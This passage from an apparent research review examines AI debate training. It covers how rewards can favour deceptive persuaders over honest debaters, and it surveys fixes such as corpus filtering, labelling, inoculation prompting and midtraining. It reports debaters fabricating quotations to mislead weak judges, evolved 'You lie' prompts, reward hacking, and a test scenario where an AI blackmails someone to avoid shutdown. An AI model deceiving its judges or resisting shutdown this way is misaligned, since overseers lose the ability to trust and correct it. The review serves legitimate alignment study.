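Prompts evolved for persuasion generalized better in most conditions, with accuracy dropping up to 13.94% less from training questions to test questions. Their accuracy on the test questions was often as good or better. One exception was the 32-billion-parameter model with 100 questions, where the prompts evolved for truth had a slight advantage. The benefit was strongest with very few questions. A rating based on three right answers can easily reward a prompt that happens to suit those three, so much of the result may reflect overfitting rather than the value of persuasion.

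The families are the closest thing to characters in these experiments. In an example run with the smallest model, rationality led at first, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. The first deception prompts were as blunt as "You lie" and "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deceptive strategies.

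Their method also keeps half of every family each round, so deception can't displace rationality however often it wins. Reinforcement learning has no such rule, so the same advantage could keep increasing the deceptive character's weight in a trained debater.

### A game the agents barely learned

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, June 2026) tested the prover–estimator game, a form of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. It is designed to stop a dishonest debater who breaks a claim into many parts and hides the error in one that is very hard to check. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a trusted checker to settle. In theory, a dishonest prover gains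 nothing against a well-calibrated estimator.

Guan and Hou played the game on QuALITY with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using stronger commercial models as the trusted checker. They say the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, but their measurements mostly show agents that hardly changed. The small prover's KL divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without improving. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

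The main training loop ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, but they list small models, shallow debates and noisy checking among their limitations. The study is good evidence that a sound game can be hard to learn, but it gives very little evidence about whether the game rewards persuaders, since neither agent became good at anything.

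### What decides the sign of the reward gap

The table compares what happened to judges in the experiments where models became more persuasive through training or selection.

| Experiment | Opponent | Last speaker | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | None | – | Fell |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | None | – | Fell |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Defends the other answer | Both at once | Rose |
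| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debate | Defends the other answer | Both at once | Rose |
| 2026 run, long debate, weak judge | Critic | Critic | Fell sharply |
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | None | – | Fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Critic with a word limit | Critic | Roughly steady |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Critic with a word limit | Critic | Fell |
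| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Critic with a word limit | Proposer | Fell more slowly |

How a judge uses an argument may matter as much as how strong the judge is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training any of them. Adding a critic, which was free to agree with the solution, clearly improved the verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. These judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once a critic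 had spoken. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Evidence helps for the same reason, but only if someone checks it. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 written words, the critic began to make up quotations and to claim that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge could have checked these claims against the problem and the solution, which it had been given, but it was still easily swayed. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a program verified the quotations, so even a careless judge had some protection.

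It is less clear how much a skilled opponent helps. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training by sampling 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each, and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions against a judge alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. These findings could both be right. Reinforcement learning can teach a proposer a trick that works on every problem, which selecting among samples for one problem can't do, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter such a trick.

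Speaking last seems to give a debater an advantage, as the belief study also found when debaters took turns. In the 2026 run, the critic used its closing speech to make an attack that nobody could answer. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer a final rebuttal before their weakened judge, the verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. The benefit with the weakened judge may not come from the order of speaking, because the extra speech also gave the judge more to read. The rebuttals were not especially honest either, and used capital letters and accusations against the critic. Nobody has yet tested whether simultaneous closing speeches would have kept the 2026 critic honest, and the formula for its reward gap suggests that they would not be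 enough while false attacks carry no penalty.

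## Can developers change the starting weights?

Developers can greatly change which character a model writes as, sometimes with only a few million tokens of text or one line in a prompt. It is much less certain that the change lasts. In some experiments a little later training undid it, and nearly all the evidence comes from assistants and coding models.

### Removing persuasive text

The earliest way for developers to change the starting weights is to delete persuaders' text from the pretraining corpus. This lowers persuaders' share and therefore their prior weight, but a developer would have to delete a lot of text. If a model followed the prompt-odds rule exactly, a developer would have to delete two thirds of persuaders' text to reduce them from 75% of debate speeches to 50%.

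Myntti and colleagues tested how the register of the training text affects a model's abilities. They trained 1.71-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on up to 100 billion tokens from one register or a mixture. They averaged each model's accuracy over nine standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Advertising and commercial sites only | 39.3 |
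| Opinion only | 44.7 |
| Descriptions of things and people only | 45.2 |
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7 |
| Instructions and descriptions | 46.6 |
| The same, with opinion | 47.5 |
| The same, with opinion and narrative | 47.2 |
| The same, with opinion, narrative and forums | 46.4 |

Only machine translations and lyrics produced worse models than advertising did. On one set of hard science questions, the advertising model did worse than random guessing. Opinion was among the best single registers. Adding it to the best mixture raised the score by about one point, even though this cut each of the other three ingredients from a third of the text to a quarter.

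One point is a small difference when each score comes from a single model. The experiment also never removed advertising from the full corpus, which is what a developer would do. A model trained only on adverts may perform poorly simply because its training data was narrow. None of the benchmarks measures honesty. Still, the results suggest that deleting sales pages would reduce ability only a little, and that deleting all argument would reduce it more. That is awkward, because common quality filters already remove most sales text, and the persuasion they leave is the kind closest to debating.

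Removing persuasive text from the corpus could also weaken the judge. A model that has never read a sales pitch may not recognise one, and a critic needs the same knowledge to expose an opponent's tricks. A developer could filter only the debater's corpus, but that might require two pretraining runs, and it could still weaken the critic, which is often the same network as the proposer. The debate experiments with language models described above all started from existing models, so none tested a filtered corpus.

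### Labelling it instead

A developer can label pretraining documents without removing any. Suppose a classifier puts a "careful" label on 90% of truth-seekers' documents and, by mistake, on 10% of persuaders'. Starting a debate prompt with that label would multiply the truth-seekers' odds by nine, from 1:3 to 3:1. Deleting every unlabelled document would have the same effect on the odds, but the model would miss whatever else it could learn from those documents.

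*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) already used control sequences, which are special markers in the text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* mentions them as one way to make undesirable training data useful.

More recent work attaches the label to a behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned a made-up token during midtraining, a stage of training on documents between pretraining and post-training. Fine-tuning then paired the token with examples of risky advice. Without the token in the prompt, the models were much less misaligned than a comparison model that skipped this midtraining. With it, they were about as misaligned as the comparison model, so the method made the bad behaviour depend on the token but did not remove it.

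*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) makes the behaviour learned in fine-tuning harder to trigger. The method trains a new token with the rest of the model frozen, uses that token as the whole system prompt during fine-tuning, and then deletes the token's entries from the model before release. Users then can't enter the token, though other wording might still trigger the same behaviour.

A label could also describe the judge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training episodes by how the developers evaluated them, so that a model can learn how its behaviour under weak evaluation relates to the behaviour the developers want. In debate, developers could truthfully tell the model in the prompt that a weak judge will decide, and later ask for answers fit for a strong judge. The paper's experiments were deliberately small and did not involve debate.

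For pretraining text, the main cost is getting the labels right, since register is a poor guide to character.

### Adding examples of honest disagreement

If removal is wasteful and labelling is hard, developers might add training text that shows the missing character, such as referee reports with the authors' replies, or debates in which a speaker gives up a bad argument and still makes a good case. They could add this text during pretraining or midtraining, or train the model to imitate it just before reward training, which is known as a supervised warm start.

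The best evidence that this can work concerns an assistant's character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in a scenario where an AI can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

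They also compared different kinds of examples in ordinary fine-tuning. About 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant simply declined to misbehave reduced misconduct across three such scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user about the user's own dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.

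By analogy, a model might learn little from a transcript in which a debater just says "I concede". It would probably learn more from a debater who explains why the objection succeeds and which parts of the case survive it.

Training on documents can also change what a model later learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. So two debaters could write the same winning speeches in training and still learn different things about what sort of character writes them.

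But there are several reasons for doubt. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use documents to prevent emergent misalignment. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as a helpful way for developers to find bugs. The model's answers then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But when they rewarded the model for cheating on coding problems, it still became broadly misaligned, more so than models that had never seen the documents.

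The same method worked when the researchers used it to create a new association. After training on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a model rewarded for cheating gave more consequence-based judgements on unrelated ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, documents can add a new link between traits more easily than override an existing one.

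If the genre-cue hypothesis is right and the language of debate already suggests a partisan, developers would find it harder to change the starting weights with documents about honest debaters. It might be fairly easy if that language suggests nobody in particular.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training can undo the effect. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fairness rules or by price. A model of about 110 billion parameters was trained on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter. It was then trained to imitate 8,192 decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether the clerk was choosing by the charter or by price. When the fair crew was later not the cheapest, the model still chose it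 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with decisions that favoured price over the charter, and the rate fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the two models still talked about the charter similarly and endorsed it about equally often. Likewise, a developer might not be able to tell whether a debater concedes good objections by asking if it believes in doing so.

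Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised the rate of fair choices by 34% when the model learned the task by imitation. When it was trained with reinforcement learning and answered without reasoning first, the difference was only 8%, although both motives earned the same reward. Baines and colleagues used one invented world for their main experiments and mostly one training run per condition, so the exact numbers may not hold in other settings or repeated runs.

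OpenAI also found that the effect faded. Its researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs, taken from the dataset that Tice and colleagues had published. They then gave both versions reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The expected difference appeared on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On realistic agent tasks, the two versions behaved about equally well on average.

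Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, but their rewards favoured harmless behaviour, so the documents and the rewards encouraged the same thing. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Debate before a gullible judge is one such case.

### Changing the prompt

Developers can most easily change the debate prompt, by calling the model an expert or a reviewer and asking it to help the judge decide correctly. Researchers have already tried this on debaters. Chen and colleagues tested a collaborative prompt that made untrained debaters much more accurate, but the "Honest Broker" critic at Google DeepMind stopped confirming correct solutions once training rewarded it for attacking them.

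Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. The developer explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaves the request out afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it under the same name.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which would normally teach the model both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

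Marks and colleagues explain the effect by what the reply implies about the assistant's character. Slipping insecure code into a reply when a user asks for help is evidence of malice, while providing the same code at the user's request is evidence only that the assistant follows instructions.

The same reasoning could apply to one-sided speeches. Suppose that, after a neutral prompt, a persuader would write such a speech 80% of the time and a truth-seeker 10% of the time. Each rewarded one-sided speech is then eight-to-one evidence that the Assistant is a persuader. Now suppose the prompt says, "You are counsel for this side. Make the strongest case you can, whether or not it is right." A persuader might comply 95% of the time and a truth-seeker 90%, since everyone involved understands counsel's role. The ratio falls to about 1.06 to one, so the speech is almost no evidence of which character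 the Assistant is. A model trained this way might argue hard in debates and remain honest when a user asks for its opinion. Pradhan and colleagues found that models keep their own opinions while advocating, which makes this more plausible.

The experiment closest to debate used Reddit's Change My View forum, where people post an opinion and others try to talk them out of it. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on 24,000 replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. In some runs, the researchers added a request for a nasty reply to the training prompt, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". Four of the five requests they tried produced a less toxic model than a safety instruction added only at the test stage. Those four models also scored slightly higher on persuasiveness, though the AI system that rated them may have given polite replies higher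 scores. The researchers wanted to remove toxicity and keep the persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show that inoculation protects honesty.

That experiment used imitation, but Jose and Stastny tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. When they told the model in the prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, it learned to cheat just as thoroughly, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. They also cite a replication in which other researchers found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

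Applying this to debate is still conjecture, and it raises problems that the coding experiments didn't face. Wichers and colleagues found that the requests that best brought out a bad behaviour before training were generally the best at inoculating against it. The best inoculation prompt for a debater would therefore tend to be the one that gives persuaders the most weight during the debates. A developer can't fully combine inoculation with expert framing in one prompt, because expert framing is meant to improve the debates, while inoculation gives up some honesty in them to protect it elsewhere.

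If the judge is good and honest arguments win, the developer wants that honesty to spread beyond the debates, but an inoculation prompt that explains every speech as counsel's work might prevent that too. One compromise would be to use the inoculation prompt only for the critic, which had the worst incentives in the 2026 debate run, and give the proposer an ordinary prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) takes a similar approach to data, using inoculation prompts on mixed examples and ordinary prompts on clean ones.

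The protection can also fail. *Don't Inoculate Everything* cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make both good and bad traits depend on features of that prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in a model they had inoculated with different words. A debater might therefore become a persuader again whenever a user mentions a judge or an opponent. Small changes in wording can also matter. In one task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary runs suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training, which would be a serious drawback for debate.

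### A better start or a better reward?

One objection to all of these methods is that the judge's reward will undo them. Suppose a developer raises the truth-seekers' starting odds tenfold, from 1:3 to 10:3, so that their weight rises from 25% to 77%. If persuaders then earn 0.1 more per debate, the truth-seekers' weight falls back to 25% in about 23 units of time under the replicator equation. Another tenfold increase in the starting odds would delay this by only another 23 units. This fits what happened to the "Honest Broker" critic.

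A KL penalty preserves some of the benefit of a better start. With the coin-flip judge and β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 in the persuaders' favour divides the truth-seekers' odds by 7.4, however long training lasts. Truth-seekers who start at 25% finish at 4%, and those who start at 77% finish at 31%. Persuaders still write most of the speeches with the better start, and the same penalty would also slow any useful learning.

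The strongest reply to the objection is that training may have more than one stable outcome. There is only one when two fixed characters compete in self-play, because the reward gap is the same whatever the mixture. But characters may improve with practice, and the model gets more practice at whichever one it uses more. Suppose each character's win rate rises by 0.2 times its current weight, and persuaders would have a 10-point advantage if both were equally practised. Truth-seekers then take over if they start with more than 75% of the weight and disappear if they start with less. If that advantage were more than 20 points, persuaders would win from any starting mixture.

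This model is invented, but something similar may have happened in *Echo Chamber*, where the mix of training text determined which solution format survived. In the ship-crew experiment, however, models with and without the charter documents ended up making roughly the same choices after reinforcement learning without reasoning. Whether training erases the effect of the starting point may therefore depend on the task, and the experiments don't yet show whether it would in debate.

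Changing the reward is a more direct approach. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in subjects outside the training. But this requires a grader who can recognise the trait, and developers want debate for questions where the supervisor can't tell a sound answer from a persuasive one.

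Some changes to the reward need less knowledge. A program can verify quotations, and a developer can cap the length of a critique or penalise attacks that the proposer shows to be false. These measures could narrow or reverse the reward gap. Changing the starting weights can do this only if the characters' win rates depend on how often the model uses them. Better starting weights probably help most once such rules have made the gap small, because a small gap takes longer to undo them and is less likely to make persuaders win whatever the starting weights are.
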